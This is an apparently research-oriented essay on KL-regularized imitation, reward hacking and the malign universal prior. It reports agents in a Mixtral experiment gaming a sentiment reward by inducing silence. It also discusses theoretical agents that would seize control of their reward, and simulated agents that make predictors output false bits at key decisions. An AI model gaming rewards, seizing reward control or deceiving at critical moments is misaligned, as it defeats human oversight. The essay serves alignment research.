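3. Compare their weights. The variant is at most $\Delta$ bits longer than $s$, so it has at least $2^{-\Delta}$ of its prior weight. Both gave the same probability to everything in $h$, so the ratio has not changed. Every program has such a variant, and together the variants therefore hold at least $2^{-\Delta}$ of the whole posterior.
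4. Add up their predictions. After $E$, all the variants predict the actions of $\pi^*$, so $\xi$ gives every sequence of actions at least $2^{-\Delta}$ times the probability that $\pi^*$ gives it. The logarithm in the KL divergence is then never above $\Delta$, and neither is its average.

The extra length covers everything the variant needs besides $s$:

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi^*\,\|\,\xi)\le\Delta=K(U)+K(E)+K\bigl(v\,\xi(h)\bigr)+d .$$

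The constant $d$ pays for the search, Bayes' rule and a few conditional instructions. (The paper's statement divides $\Delta$ by $\log 2$, but the steps above give $\Delta$ bits.)

The term $K(v\,\xi(h))$ appears because the search can't approximate the expected utility of a policy given $h$, which is a ratio, from below. It can approximate the expected utility multiplied by $\xi(h)$, so it needs the target in that form. If the history contains a million bits of information, $\xi(h)$ is about $2^{-1{,}000{,}000}$. Writing down the exponent takes about 20 bits, and another ten or so are enough to place $v$ within 0.1 per cent of $V^*$. Since $v$ is free, one can also pick a value that makes the product simpler.

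These variants are exceptions triggered by an event, and the mixture gives them little weight, as it does other exceptions. They are useful to the agent because they all switch to the same policy, so their weights add up instead of cancelling out.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that $\Delta$ is 200 bits. An agent allowed to diverge from the imitator by 200 bits in total can then get an expected utility above $v$ for the rest of its life, whatever the demonstrator would have done. If it acts for a million steps, the divergence averages 0.0002 bits per step. Most of the divergence comes from the switch to $\pi^*$. Following $\pi^*$ afterwards adds almost none, because actions that fit $\pi^*$ lead the imitator to assign high probability to a variant.

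The agent can imitate the demonstrator perfectly until $E$ occurs, so it can keep its whole budget to use afterwards.

Whether this is dangerous depends on the utility function. Cohen and colleagues consider an agent whose utility is the sum of its rewards, and which could secure the maximum reward forever by taking control of whatever sets the reward. They assume that near-maximal reward requires something like this. The theorem would be no cause for concern if a high score meant a good outcome.

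Only sampling actions from the imitator is different, because a 200-bit exception has a prior share of $2^{-200}$ and sampling does not search for it. Cohen and Hutter, in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, argue that advanced imitation learners would likely not cause human extinction. The theorem concerns an optimiser that searches among the things an imitator has not excluded.

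### Why more data help so slowly

More demonstrations do not fix the problem. The variants have made no wrong predictions, so more data do not lower their weight relative to the programs they copy. More data can only use up the simple events. Once an event has happened, it can no longer serve as $E$, and the agent has to wait for one that takes more bits to describe.

Proposition 2 shows how slowly this raises the divergence needed. The event "it is now step $T$" has a complexity of about $K(T)$. At step $t$, the simplest such event still to come therefore has the complexity of the simplest number from $t$ onwards. This is $m(t)$, the function that governs the weight of later exceptions, and it grows more slowly than any computable function that goes to infinity. Even a developer who multiplies the training data by a trillion may be able to allow only a few more bits of divergence.

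Cohen and colleagues also treat the bound as otherwise independent of the amount of data. This is slightly too strong, because $K(v\,\xi(h))$ can grow too. A history with a trillion bits of information needs an exponent of about 40 bits instead of 20. But this growth is only logarithmic, so it does little for safety.

They compare the proposition with self-driving cars, which still meet new road conditions after enormous amounts of driving. The comparison is loose because the theorem is strongest for simple events, and a new road condition may not be simple to describe.

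The contrast with a world of finitely many situations is instructive. *Demonstration-Regularized RL* (2023) studies agents that return to the same states over and over, and shows that the divergence from the expert to the imitator falls roughly in proportion to the number of demonstrations. Its imitator estimates the probability of an action in a given state as

$$\frac{\text{times the expert chose it}+1}{\text{visits to the state}+\text{number of actions}}.$$

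Suppose there are four actions and the expert always chooses the same one. After 1,000 visits, the expert's divergence from the imitator in that state is 0.0043 bits, and after a million visits it is a thousandth of that. If the agent always chooses an action the expert never chose, its divergence from the imitator rises only from 10 bits to 20 over the same period. So even here, training reduces the expert's divergence much faster than it increases the agent's, which is the one that constrains the agent.

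However, the agent's penalty under this imitator is 10 or 20 bits at every visit, so a hundred departures add up to 1,000 bits or more. The imitator has no hypothesis in which the expert's habits suddenly change. A universal mixture includes many such hypotheses, and after a few departures it assigns a higher probability to further departures.

### A teacher who stops talking

Cohen and colleagues tested part of the argument on Mixtral-8x7B, a language model trained to predict text. The agent played a teacher in a written conversation, while Mixtral wrote the student's lines. After each student reply, a small sentiment classifier scored how positive the reply was, from 0 to 1, and this score was the agent's reward. An episode ended when the transcript reached 256 tokens (words or pieces of words). Mixtral also served as the reference model for the teacher's lines.

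The researchers first tried the usual method of subtracting a fixed penalty per token, but had trouble setting its size. A low penalty stopped mattering once the agent found a strategy with enough reward, and a high one prevented the agent from learning anything. They then designed a network that could not exceed a total KL budget for the episode, and tested budgets of 10 and 20 nats (about 14 and 29 bits). They trained three agents with the 20-nat budget and four with the 10-nat budget, but discarded one of the four because it got much less reward than the others.

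The agents moved towards saying nothing. The student usually answered an empty line with another empty line, which the classifier scored as neutral, at 0.5. With a limit of 20 nats, the agent could diverge from Mixtral enough early in the conversation to establish the silence, after which Mixtral also assigned a high probability to more silence. The agent also switched from double to single spacing, so that more replies, and more rewards, fitted into the 256 tokens. With a limit of 10 nats, it could not change the spacing or make the student silent every time, but it used almost all of the 10 nats to move in that direction.

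GPT-3.5-turbo then compared pairs of transcripts:

| Comparison | Judged better | Judged more complex or unpredictable |
|---|---|---|
| 10-nat agent and base model | Base model, 84.7% | Base model, 71.0% |
| 20-nat agent and base model | Base model, 88.7% | Base model, 96.0% |
| 20-nat agent and 10-nat agent | 10-nat agent, 82.3% | 10-nat agent, 85.7% |

The margins of error are 2 to 5 percentage points, so the ranking under this judge is clear. The agents had found simple behavior that earned high reward but made the conversation worse.

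The researchers also retrained the agents on 512-token episodes with the same total divergence budgets, which halved the maximum average divergence per token. The share of empty replies still stayed about the same with 10 nats and rose with 20, because longer episodes left more time after the switch. Cohen and colleagues conclude that developers should monitor the total divergence rather than the average per token. This seems right for any behavior that adds little divergence once it has started.

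Cohen and colleagues also argue that the agents were further from human teachers than from Mixtral. With a budget of 10 nats, an agent can make a behavior certain only if the model shows it in at least one in about 22,000 conversations. They doubt that a human teacher would keep saying nothing in response to remarks such as "I didn't want to bother you" in even one of 22,000 real conversations. This is plausible, but they estimated the human frequency by judgement rather than measurement.

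Cohen and colleagues say that their experiment did not verify one premise of the theorem, that near-optimal policies have short descriptions. The harmful policy in the theorem is simple because a short program can find it by searching for high reward, whereas silence in the experiment is simple anyway and happens to score well. Cohen and colleagues consider the rest of the argument confirmed, because the imitator did not readily rule out simple behavior and the agent exploited this. That is fair, although a language model that tends to continue any repeated pattern would produce the same result whether or not it resembled a Bayesian mixture.

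### Results with other models

In later experiments, a KL penalty also often failed to stop agents from exploiting a faulty reward, but the evidence is mixed. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026), researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B on rewards from a judge based on Qwen3-14B and used a stronger model, gpt-oss-120b, to evaluate the results. The trained models exploited the judge to a similar degree with no penalty and with penalty weights of 0.001, 0.01, 0.05 and 0.1.

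*Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) compares the KL penalty with a method that steers training towards solutions where small changes to the network have little effect. The reward model tends to be more accurate there, and the method did better than the penalty across several tasks. The method is meant to keep the agent where the reward can be trusted, rather than close to a demonstrator.

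On the other side, *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) reports that the penalty significantly reduces such exploitation but also restricts what the model can learn. *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025) reports that well-tuned training with a KL constraint stayed stable on Pythia 6.9B, a small open model, while using only a small KL budget. The budget that worked varied with model size. An alternative without a reference model drifted and over-optimised the reward, at least on the 2.8-billion-parameter version, even with very small updates.

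The penalty can be useful in practice, but a low penalty does not guarantee good behavior. These experiments leave the premise untested because they measure whether agents exploit a reward, not how long the shortest description of their policy is. They also don't check whether an agent changes its behavior when an unprecedented event occurs.

### An imitator that asks for help

Cohen and colleagues' remedy keeps the KL penalty but changes the imitator. It uses the imitator from *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021), which by design underestimates the probability of every action and, with the remaining probability, queries the demonstrator for an action.

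At each step, the imitator ranks its hypotheses about the demonstrator by posterior weight. It keeps a hypothesis if its weight is at least $\alpha$ times the combined weight of that hypothesis and all those ranked above it. Then, for each action, it takes the lowest probability that any of the hypotheses on this list gives:

$$\nu_\alpha(a\mid h)=\min_{\nu\in\text{top set}}\nu(a\mid h).$$

Suppose the weights are 0.6, 0.3, 0.08 and 0.02, and $\alpha$ is 0.05. Only the first three hypotheses make the list. If they give action A probabilities of 0.7, 0.6 and 0.5, and action B probabilities of 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5, the minimum is 0.5 for A and 0.3 for B. The imitator picks A 50 per cent of the time and B 30 per cent, and asks for help the remaining 20 per cent.

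The true hypothesis about the demonstrator, $\tau$, might drop off the list after a run of unlikely actions. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda prove that the probability of this ever happening is at most $\alpha/w$, where $w$ is the prior weight of $\tau$. If $\alpha$ is one per cent of $w$, $\tau$ stays on the list forever with a probability of at least 99 per cent.

As long as it does, the minimum can't exceed $\tau$'s own probability for any action. Replacing $\tau$ with $\nu_\alpha$ therefore makes every denominator in the KL divergence smaller or leaves it unchanged, so

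$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\nu_\alpha)\ge\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\tau).$$

An agent that stays within $b$ bits of this imitator also stays within $b$ bits of the demonstrator. If the demonstrator would never press the button, the agent won't either, whatever the reward.

The variants in the proof of Theorem 1 lose their force here. A variant that predicts $\pi^*$ after the event $E$ can't raise the probability of any action, because the true hypothesis holds the minimum down. If the variant is on the list, all it can do is lower other probabilities and make the imitator ask for help. Cohen and colleagues sum up the new principle as "Don't do anything I mightn't do". (Cohen has also put the same imitator forward as a defence against malign hypotheses.)

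An agent that optimises against $\nu_\alpha$ must sometimes be allowed not to act. If the minimum probabilities add up to 0.8, any choice of action incurs a penalty of at least $\log_2(1/0.8)$, or 0.32 bits. If the hypotheses disagree completely, the sum is zero and every choice has an infinite penalty, so the agent has to hand over to the demonstrator.

### How often it has to ask

An imitator that always asked for help would satisfy all this trivially. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda exclude this case with a theorem that limits how often the imitator asks. Let $\theta_t$ be the probability of asking at step $t$, and $|\mathcal A|$ the number of possible actions. Then

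$$\mathbb E\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\theta_t^3\le|\mathcal A|\,\alpha^{-3}\left(\frac{24}{w}+12\right).$$

Because the sum is finite, the probability of asking goes to zero, but the number of questions can still be infinite. If $\theta_t$ fell as $1/\sqrt t$, the cubes would add up to about 2.6, but the imitator would ask about 2,000 times in the first million steps and never stop asking.

The bound is also very large. Suppose the demonstrator has a prior weight $w$ of 1 in 100, there are two actions, and $\alpha$ is 0.0001. The bound is then about $5\times10^{15}$, so the imitator could ask with a probability of 10 per cent at about $5\times10^{18}$ steps. Since $\alpha$ must be smaller than $w$, the bound grows as the fourth power of $1/w$. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda call this a weakness and do not know whether a better rate is possible.

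They also bound the probability of a bad event when the imitator chooses actions in place of the demonstrator. The bound goes to zero as the event's probability under the demonstrator does, but very slowly. With the same numbers and 1,000 steps, the bound is below 1 only for events that the demonstrator would cause with probability below about $10^{-7{,}000{,}000}$.

The imitator did far better in a toy example than the theorem guarantees. A travel agent describes suitable restaurants for three demanding clients by setting four yes-or-no features, each with a fixed probability that depends on the client. There are 531,441 hypotheses about these probabilities. With $\alpha=10^{-14}$, the imitator asked for help an average of about 487 times in 32,768 steps over 20 runs, and no client ever left. The theorem's bound on the sum of cubes was about $2\times10^{50}$. The example suits the method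 because every recommendation the demonstrator makes is evidence against many hypotheses.

Paul Christiano describes a case that this imitator handles badly in the discussion of *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, Cohen's forum post about it. There are $N$ equally likely hypotheses, one of which is right, and $N$ decisions. At one decision, unknown in advance, all the wrong hypotheses predict the same disastrous action. At each of the others, a single wrong hypothesis predicts something other than the correct action. The imitator cannot tell these decisions apart and must ask at all of them, so the number of questions grows as $1/w$. For a demonstrator who takes a thousand bits to describe, that would be about $2^{1000}$ questions.

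Cohen accepts the example but thinks it unrealistic, at least early on, when most wrong hypotheses fail in large groups. Half of them might fail at the first observation and half of the rest at the second, in which case the number of questions grows only with $\log(1/w)$. If the imitator watched the demonstrator for a long time before starting to act, $w$ would rise during this phase.

Kosoy sketches another way to reduce the number of questions if the demonstrator is deterministic and there are two actions. Suppose the true hypothesis has a prior weight of at least $\delta$, and all the harmful ones together have at most $\varepsilon$. The imitator discards everything lighter than $\delta$ and asks only when the harmful hypotheses could tip the balance between the two actions. While much more than $\varepsilon$ of the weight remains, each question eliminates about half of it. After that,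 each question eliminates at least one hypothesis. The total is of order

$$\log\frac1\varepsilon+\frac{\varepsilon}{\delta}.$$

With $\varepsilon=2^{-100}$ and $\delta=2^{-110}$, this is about 1,100 questions instead of $2^{110}$. Christiano agrees that this settles the matter for deterministic demonstrators, but he does not agree that $\varepsilon/\delta$ is small. He adds that running so many hypotheses could make each prediction require a lot of computation.

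### What the remedy requires

The guarantee holds only if the true demonstrator is among the hypotheses and someone chooses $\alpha$ below the demonstrator's prior weight. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda say that the first condition is often unrealistic and that they can offer no general advice on the second. If $\alpha$ is too large, the true hypothesis may drop off the list, and the guarantee then no longer holds, while too small an $\alpha$ makes the list so long that the imitator constantly queries the demonstrator.

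Taking a minimum is easy given a list of models. *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (2025) describes a procedure for $k$ models that draws an output from their average distribution and accepts it with a probability that depends on the $s$ smallest probabilities the models give it. If it accepts nothing in $R$ rounds, it abstains. With $s=1$ and $R=1$, it returns each output with exactly the minimum probability that any of the models gives it, as the pessimistic imitator does.

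More rounds reduce abstentions but raise the probabilities. In the example with minimum probabilities of 0.5 and 0.3, a second round raises the probability of B to 0.36, which is too high if the demonstrator's own probability is 0.3. *Ensembling Language Models with Sequential Monte Carlo* (2026) includes a minimum rule that rescales the probabilities to sum to one, which would give B 0.375. Rescaling makes sense for producing text, but it removes the underestimate that the safety argument depends on.

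The hard part is making sure that one of the models is right about the demonstrator. Several networks trained on similar data may share the same mistake, in which case their minimum contains it too. Cohen and colleagues suggest an ensemble as a possible first step, but are reluctant to endorse one where a catastrophe is possible without a strong argument that it covers all the relevant hypotheses. They could not test their remedy because nobody knows how to approximate it efficiently.

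Such an agent is also limited in what it can achieve. In a LessWrong discussion of *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, one commenter objects that the plan stops working once we want an AI to do something the demonstrator couldn't. Curing malaria might require steps that no person would take. Another commenter replies that extrapolating from past rewards has limits too, and that imitation isn't obviously more limited.

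The objection holds for plans that the demonstrator would never follow. But a budget of 20 bits lets the agent reliably do anything the demonstrator would do once in a million attempts, which for many tasks allows far better results than a typical attempt. Cohen and colleagues therefore expect only "decently-superhuman" performance. The same budget also lets the agent do something terrible every time if the demonstrator would do it once in a million attempts, so the remedy protects fully only against acts the demonstrator would never commit.

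### Does an ideal learner tell us anything about real ones?

Cohen and colleagues concede that the main limitation of Theorem 1, their negative result, is that nobody trains agents against a universal mixture. They answer that Solomonoff induction represents extremely careful and open-minded reasoning, so if something goes wrong there, we should be wary of the same problem in learners that become more careful and open-minded.

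For the proof to carry over to a bounded imitator, the imitator's class of hypotheses must contain the variants, as the ideal one's does. Adding a check for $E$ and a search for $\pi^*$ must therefore not push a program over the limits on length or time. The check takes little computation, but the search takes a lot. If each prediction may take only a million steps, a program that plans far ahead won't finish, so the imitator cannot include it.

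This may make a bounded imitator safer in one respect. Suppose a harmful plan has 1,000 actions, and the imitator can predict each one no better than a random choice among four. The penalty for following the plan is then 2,000 bits, even if a short but slow program could have generated it. An agent with much more computing power than its imitator could find such plans, but the penalty would be too large for it to follow them. Silence would still incur only a small penalty under any imitator that can detect a repeated pattern, since predicting it requires no planning.

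The length of the utility function also matters. If a variant had to contain a reward model with billions of parameters, $K(U)$ alone would be billions of bits, and the theorem would not show that a realistic budget allows the variant's behaviour. Cohen and colleagues avoid this by treating rewards as observations, so $U$ only has to add them up and the mixture learns to predict them from the history. If the imitator's history contained no rewards, a variant would have much less information for predicting them.

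A bounded imitator therefore need not fail in the way the theorem describes, but it has no guarantee of safety either. The button example works with any imitator that gives a small probability to something the demonstrator would never do, even if the imitator isn't a universal mixture. A trained network may give such an action a far higher probability than the ideal mixture would, especially after an event unlike anything in its training data. Anyone can compute the probability that a network gives to a particular sequence of actions, and so check how large a penalty a known kind of bad behavior would incur. It is much harder to find bad behavior that incurs little penalty and that nobody has thought of, and training an agent for reward amounts to searching for it.

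## Programs whose predictions are chosen by agents

The theorem about imitators uses a harmful program constructed for the proof. Paul Christiano argued in 2016 that the universal prior already contains similar programs, because a short program can simulate a universe in which intelligent beings evolve. Those beings might work out that somebody elsewhere uses the universal prior to make decisions. They could then make their program a malign hypothesis, which matches that person's data for years and then outputs a false bit when an important decision depends on the forecast.

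*The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* (Mark Xu, 2020) expands the argument and collects objections to it. The argument depends on four premises: (1) some short programs contain agents, (2) some of those agents want to influence strangers in other universes, (3) they can control what their program prints, and (4) their program is shorter than the intended one, or at least not much longer. The intended program describes the physical world and reads the user's data from it.

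### Short programs that contain agents

Xu estimates the length of such a program using Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by a simple rule. In one programming language, the game takes six bytes of code, which carry about four bytes of information. Xu allows eight bytes for a starting pattern and two for a rule that reads one cell at regular intervals, and puts the total at perhaps 16 bytes, or 128 bits. To be safe, he gives a range of 10 to 1,000 bytes. He estimates that identifying one important decision made with one particular prior takes at least a megabyte of data.

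The megabyte figure overstates the available room. If it includes a record of chance events, both the agents' program and the intended program have to encode them, so only the rest of the description can favor either. The eight bytes for the starting pattern are also a guess. People have found a ten-cell pattern that grows forever and, in a variant of the game, a 12-cell pattern that copies itself, but growth and copying are far short of intelligence. One reviewer of the essay complains that nobody has tried to count the universes with such agents, or the users of the prior, among programs of a given length.

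### Why the agents would try

If the agents find that their physics is simple, they can infer that their behavior affects the universal prior. They could gain resources by influencing the decisions of someone elsewhere who uses that prior, for example if that user then runs a program that serves the agents' goals.

The agents would need a great deal of computing power to study other universes, and might prefer to use it in their own. Christiano replies, in the discussion of *Response to What does the universal prior actually look like*, that they could make the attempt with a probability of only 1 per cent. This would lower the weight of the hypothesis by less than 7 bits.

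Different agents might also push the same decision in opposite directions, so that their influence cancels out. Xu replies that a program's weight falls exponentially with its length, so a single simple universe may dominate, and few agents in other universes may care about the same decision. If agents in a hundred equally influential universes did compete, those in each universe could act with a probability of 1 per cent, or they could bargain with those in the others.

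The blogger nostalgebraist (2024) raises a more basic objection in *Am I confused about the malign universal prior argument*. Nobody in a computable universe can use the exact universal prior, so agents in such a universe can't simulate anyone who does. They can simulate people who use a practical substitute, but a practical predictor would favor fast programs and give little weight to one that has to simulate galaxies before it prints anything useful. The agents can therefore study only the practical predictors, which they can't influence, even though they can influence the exact prior.

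Self-simulation makes this worse. To see how a user will treat their program, the agents have to simulate a user running it, which means simulating themselves at reduced speed, so they have already printed a given bit by the time the simulated user reads it.

One commenter replies that approximate knowledge is enough, just as an expert who is one of ten advisers to a government can guess which signals will earn its trust without building a copy of the government. nostalgebraist answers that when a prior contains agents who reason about that same prior, a small error may change the whole outcome, much as a thin layer of air around a wing changes the forces on it. In the LessWrong copy of *Am I confused about the malign universal prior argument*, another participant says "the hypothetical is confused", because everything depends on how the user got access to an uncomputable prior.

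The adviser example makes it plausible that agents could recognise the kind of decision they want to influence. It gives less reason to think they could choose the false bit, because they would need to foresee its consequences in a world that their simulation has not reached yet.

### An output tape the agents cannot see

Cohen objects that agents inside a program have no way to observe what it prints. He considers a machine with ten internal states, two work tapes and an input tape. It has 80 output instructions, each of which may write a 0, write a 1 or do nothing. Agents who know everything else about the machine still face $3^{80}$ (about $10^{38}$) possible sets of output instructions. Nothing they observe favors one set over another, so they can only guess, however intelligent they are.

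Christiano replies that the intended program has the same difficulty. The bits on a hard drive do not match any simple instruction of a machine that simulates physics, so the program needs many extra instructions to find and read them. He therefore compares the share of all possible output rules that read a particular camera on Earth with the share that read something a civilization could control. A civilization could write its message in star-sized clumps of matter, in the highest-energy events in the universe, or on a quadrillion cameras, and could use many channels at once without learning whether any worked. Christiano thinks the second share is far larger, although he grants that a camera on early Earth has an advantage because the world then contained fewer other things to read.

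Agents may be unable to control the simplest channels, because a rule that reads a cell from step 0 outputs many bits before any agents evolve. Xu replies that the user's data also start at some particular time, and that specifying "start at step $10^{100}$" takes few extra bits.

Cohen's point does not rule out the argument. If only one in $2^{100}$ output rules suits the agents, specifying such a rule takes about 100 bits. The strength of the argument depends on how this compares with the number of bits needed to specify the intended program's own output rule.

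### Counting the bits

The agents study other universes and choose which data to imitate, so their program doesn't have to specify the user's data directly. If they choose at random among $N$ streams of data, specifying any particular stream takes $\log_2N$ bits. They can shorten the list by ignoring users whose machines make the agents' own universe complicated. Xu guesses that only one universe in a million to one in a billion would remain, and that perhaps one decision in a thousand is important enough for the agents to consider. Together, these restrictions reduce the number of bits needed by 30 to 40.

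With invented numbers, the comparison might look like this:

| Part of the description | Intended program | Agents' program |
|---|---|---|
| Physics and starting conditions | 400 bits | 400 bits |
| Finding and reading the output | 300 bits | 223 bits |
| Agents decide to try (1 per cent) | – | 7 bits |
| Agents choose this stream among a trillion | – | 40 bits |
| Total | 700 bits | 670 bits |

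If both programs have predicted the data equally well, the agents' program has $2^{30}$ times the weight of the intended one. When the agents' program then prints a false bit, a mixture of the two gives the true bit a probability of about one in a billion.

If reading the agents' output took 283 bits instead of 223, their program would be 730 bits long, and the odds would become a billion to one against the agents. Nobody knows any of the entries to within 60 bits, yet a change of that size in this one takes the agents from almost complete control of the mixture to almost none.

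A malign program can matter to an optimiser even if its share is only one in a billion, or about 2^-30. As with the Bayesian imitator, an agent with a divergence budget of 30 bits could follow the malign program's predictions every time. If the agents' program is 30 bits ahead of the intended one, an imitator that asks for help when its leading hypotheses disagree must set its threshold for listing hypotheses below about one in a billion to keep the intended program among them.

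Cohen disputes the last row of the table. If concentrating on important users of the prior saves so many bits, a program could apply that rule directly, without simulating anyone. It would have the same advantage but contain no agents with a reason to make it print a false bit. Christiano expects that specifying the rule directly takes more bits than specifying a simple universe whose inhabitants discover it.

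### Wyeth's change of mind

Wyeth (2025), in *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument*, rejects a common objection that he used to accept: if the universal prior gives serious weight to the possibility of a simulation, then so should we, and there is no attack. He now thinks the prior is mistaken here. Anyone who makes predictions about our universe is part of it, but Solomonoff induction has no bias towards hypotheses in which some physical predictor receives the data. It does not favour observations from a robot's camera over observations from inside a star or a dust cloud. The intended program therefore needs extra bits to single out the robot, while agents who care only about decision-makers have fewer places to consider.

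Wyeth quotes a comparison by Wei Dai in which both universes have the same physics. The intended program then consists of the physics, the starting conditions and a pointer to the real planet. The rival has the same physics but different starting conditions and a pointer to a simulated planet, and is about as long. Dai suggests that a civilization with a trillion simulations would easily outweigh the original. Wyeth denies that running a trillion copies multiplies the weight by a trillion. Wyeth seems right, since pointing to one copy among a trillion generally takes up to 40 more bits, which cancels the gain from having more copies.

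Wyeth still has doubts because the argument depends on many assumptions. The agents' universe must be simple, and intelligent life must evolve in it without the program describing that life. This must happen fairly early, because a pointer to a very late time may take many bits. The inhabitants must have enormous computing power and care about universes they can never visit, though Wyeth suspects that caring about such universes is a philosophical mistake. If other civilizations try the same thing, the inhabitants may also have to coordinate with them. The user's universe must also be computable. Wyeth guesses that the prior "probably isn't malign 'in practice'", although he no longer finds an obvious logical flaw in the argument.

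### One large error within the bound

Xu points out that when agents choose a program's predictions, the program can predict correctly and then deviate without anyone adding an exception to it. The program contains only physics, a starting pattern and an output rule, and the agents choose when to deviate for their own reasons. A familiar objection is that a program which predicts correctly and then deviates must be longer than one which never deviates, but this holds for exceptions that someone adds to a rule.

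Still, the agents can't choose just any step at which to depart from the true sequence. If their program first departs from it at step $n$, then by the same reasoning as for a zero after $n$ ones, the combined length of their program and the true sequence's program must be at least $K(n)$, less a constant. In the example, the two programs total 1,370 bits, while specifying a typical step around the trillionth takes about 50 bits, so the agents have many steps to choose from.

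Wyeth uses the same property of step numbers to argue that the threat decreases over time. Moments that are simple to specify become rare, and a user who has passed many of them without incident should eventually conclude that no one will intervene. But this takes a very long time, as it does for other exceptions at simple step numbers. Dai also argues that the agents could abandon each simulation after an intervention and restart from an untouched copy, so passing one dangerous moment gives the user little evidence about the next.

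The total error bound does not prevent the false prediction. In the example, the intended program is 700 bits long, so the mixture's total log loss on the true data is at most 700 bits. A false prediction at odds of a billion to one adds 30 bits to that loss. The bound therefore allows 23 such errors, and one may be enough if the user acts on it and can't undo the result.

Bushnaq and another commenter disagree about this in the discussion of *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument*. Bushnaq relies on his bound for mixtures with limits on length and running time. The other commenter accepts the bound but says that a malign program can have a small average error, well below the bound, and still make its errors at the moments that matter. The bound supports Bushnaq's claim that the mixture predicts well overall, but it doesn't rule out the commenter's scenario.

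### Must the predictions affect the world?

In a review of *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign*, John Wentworth argues that enough data will remove the agents' influence in any computable world. To keep steering the predictions, the agents have to keep making errors, and each error reduces their weight. The guarantee fails only if the world contains other Solomonoff inductors or reacts to this one's forecasts, because such a world is not computable. Wentworth concludes that the prior's malignity is a symptom of the general problem of predicting a world that includes the predictor, and he expects it to disappear once someone solves that problem.

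Christiano replies that the agents only need there to be some important decisions on which the user gets no feedback, and to be able to recognise them. They can then predict falsely on those decisions and honestly everywhere else. If the true answer never arrives, a false prediction doesn't reduce their program's weight, just as a program keeps its weight when it is wrong about an action that is never tried. He agrees that the problem is unimportant if the user gets feedback on every important decision and has time to recover from mistakes.

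Wentworth accepts the emphasis on feedback, but thinks what matters is being able to tell which answers are right, so that one can train on suitable examples beforehand. Christiano adds that one must also find the right examples, because otherwise the predictor's first failure may be the catastrophe.

Wentworth is right that the agents can't steer a well-observed sequence forever. But his argument doesn't establish when their influence ends, and he notes that nobody can compute how much data is enough. A single false forecast can do harm when somebody acts on it, even if the world hasn't reacted to anything before the forecast was made.

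### Possible repairs

In *Some problems with making induction benign, and approaches to them*, Taylor imagines a system that must predict what a person will write after thinking for a year in a sealed room. She tries several repairs and finds a way around each.

If the predictor started from the fact that it is a physical device of a certain kind that has received certain data, it would need fewer bits to locate itself. But aliens could build many devices of the same kind, feed them the same data, and then send them a message. Most devices with this history would then receive the aliens' message next, so the predictor should expect to receive it too.

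If the predictor ignored simulated people, the aliens could instead run real planets as "zoos" and influence what the person there writes. One possible repair, which Taylor is pessimistic about, is to weight each device by how much of the universe its decisions affect, since a natural Earth probably has more influence than a zoo. But this requires knowing which parts of the universe matter before making any predictions, and aliens could exploit a mistake by giving their zoos access to an overweighted region.

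A commenter proposes two stages. The first would let hypotheses refer to the predictor's own source code in few bits, which would bring the intended program's length close to that of the malign ones. In the example, finding the data would take 200 fewer bits, leaving the intended program at 500 bits, compared with 670 for the malign one. But the malign program might shrink by the same amount if its aliens run the same source code in their zoos. In the second stage, an agent that learns a person's goals could give little weight to periods about which the remaining hypotheses disagree.

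Xu suggests choosing the universal machine at random, using precise historical data that would take anyone a lot of computation to simulate. Agents who don't know which machine the user will choose can't concentrate on users who favor their universe. This fails if some universes can simulate history with little computation, or if many civilizations pool their efforts.

Kosoy, in another review of *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign*, blames the problem on hypotheses that describe the predictor's own observations. They all need "bridge rules", which say how the physical world produces those observations, and malign programs win by having shorter ones. In her theory of infra-Bayesian physicalism, hypotheses describe the physical world directly. A malign hypothesis then has no bridge rule to shorten, and she sees no reason why it should explain the laws of physics better than the true one does.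 Christiano agrees that this removes one of the malign agents' advantages, but not that it brings the true hypothesis to within 30 bits of the malign one. He would have an AI judge actions by their effects on what it values rather than by its predicted experiences. Malign programs may dominate its forecast of what it will see next, but perhaps not its forecast of what happens to the things it cares about. Kosoy hopes for a theorem that a user and an AI in the same universe must reach the same beliefs, but has neither a proof nor an exact statement.

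### What a time limit changes

A full simulation of a universe takes far too long for any practical predictor. If the program that simulates the agents' universe must run for $2^{200}$ steps (about $10^{60}$) before it prints anything useful, the speed prior $S_{Kt}$ penalizes it by 200 bits. A limit of a million steps per prediction excludes the program.

The same limit also removes the intended program if that program simulates its universe from the beginning. One commenter on *Changing my mind about Christiano’s malign prior argument* objects that the surviving programs are then no longer theories of the world, and that one of them may be an efficient learner with its own goals. Bushnaq replies that most of science also uses approximations that take little computation instead of simulating everything, and that he only wants a computable predictor that works well.

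He also doubts that a program containing a general learner would ever be the shortest way to obtain a simpler program's predictions. The commenter thinks it could be, because a learner may take fewer bits to describe than a moderately complicated world. But a learner that starts without knowledge of the world predicts badly until it acquires that knowledge, and those errors count against it. To do better overall, it needs a prior that suits the world better than the outer mixture's does, which is possible, particularly if someone chose the outer machine badly.

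A malign program may not need to simulate anyone. Taylor describes a hypothesis that reasons abstractly about the probability that Earth is in a zoo, and says such a hypothesis could be short and fast. A commenter asks how the program could know what the aliens want it to print without simulating them. The program could only estimate this from general considerations. Kosoy calls such reasoning "metacosmology", the study of which simple universes produce intelligent life and what that life tends to want. She thinks the risk applies to any powerful predictor that prefers simple explanations, describes the world from its own point of view and can reason this way, including one based on a speed prior or a neural network.

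A bounded program has to do this reasoning within the same computing budget as its ordinary prediction. In the earlier mixture of $2^{41}$ programs with a million steps each, one program gets less than a trillionth of the learner's computing time. In that time, it has to predict the data about as well as the best competing programs, recognise an important decision and choose a useful false prediction. The gap between the program's computing time and the learner's is much wider than the gap in the example of the adviser and the government. But a neural network doesn't divide its computation equally among $2^{41}$ programs, and a learning process inside it could use a large share of the total.

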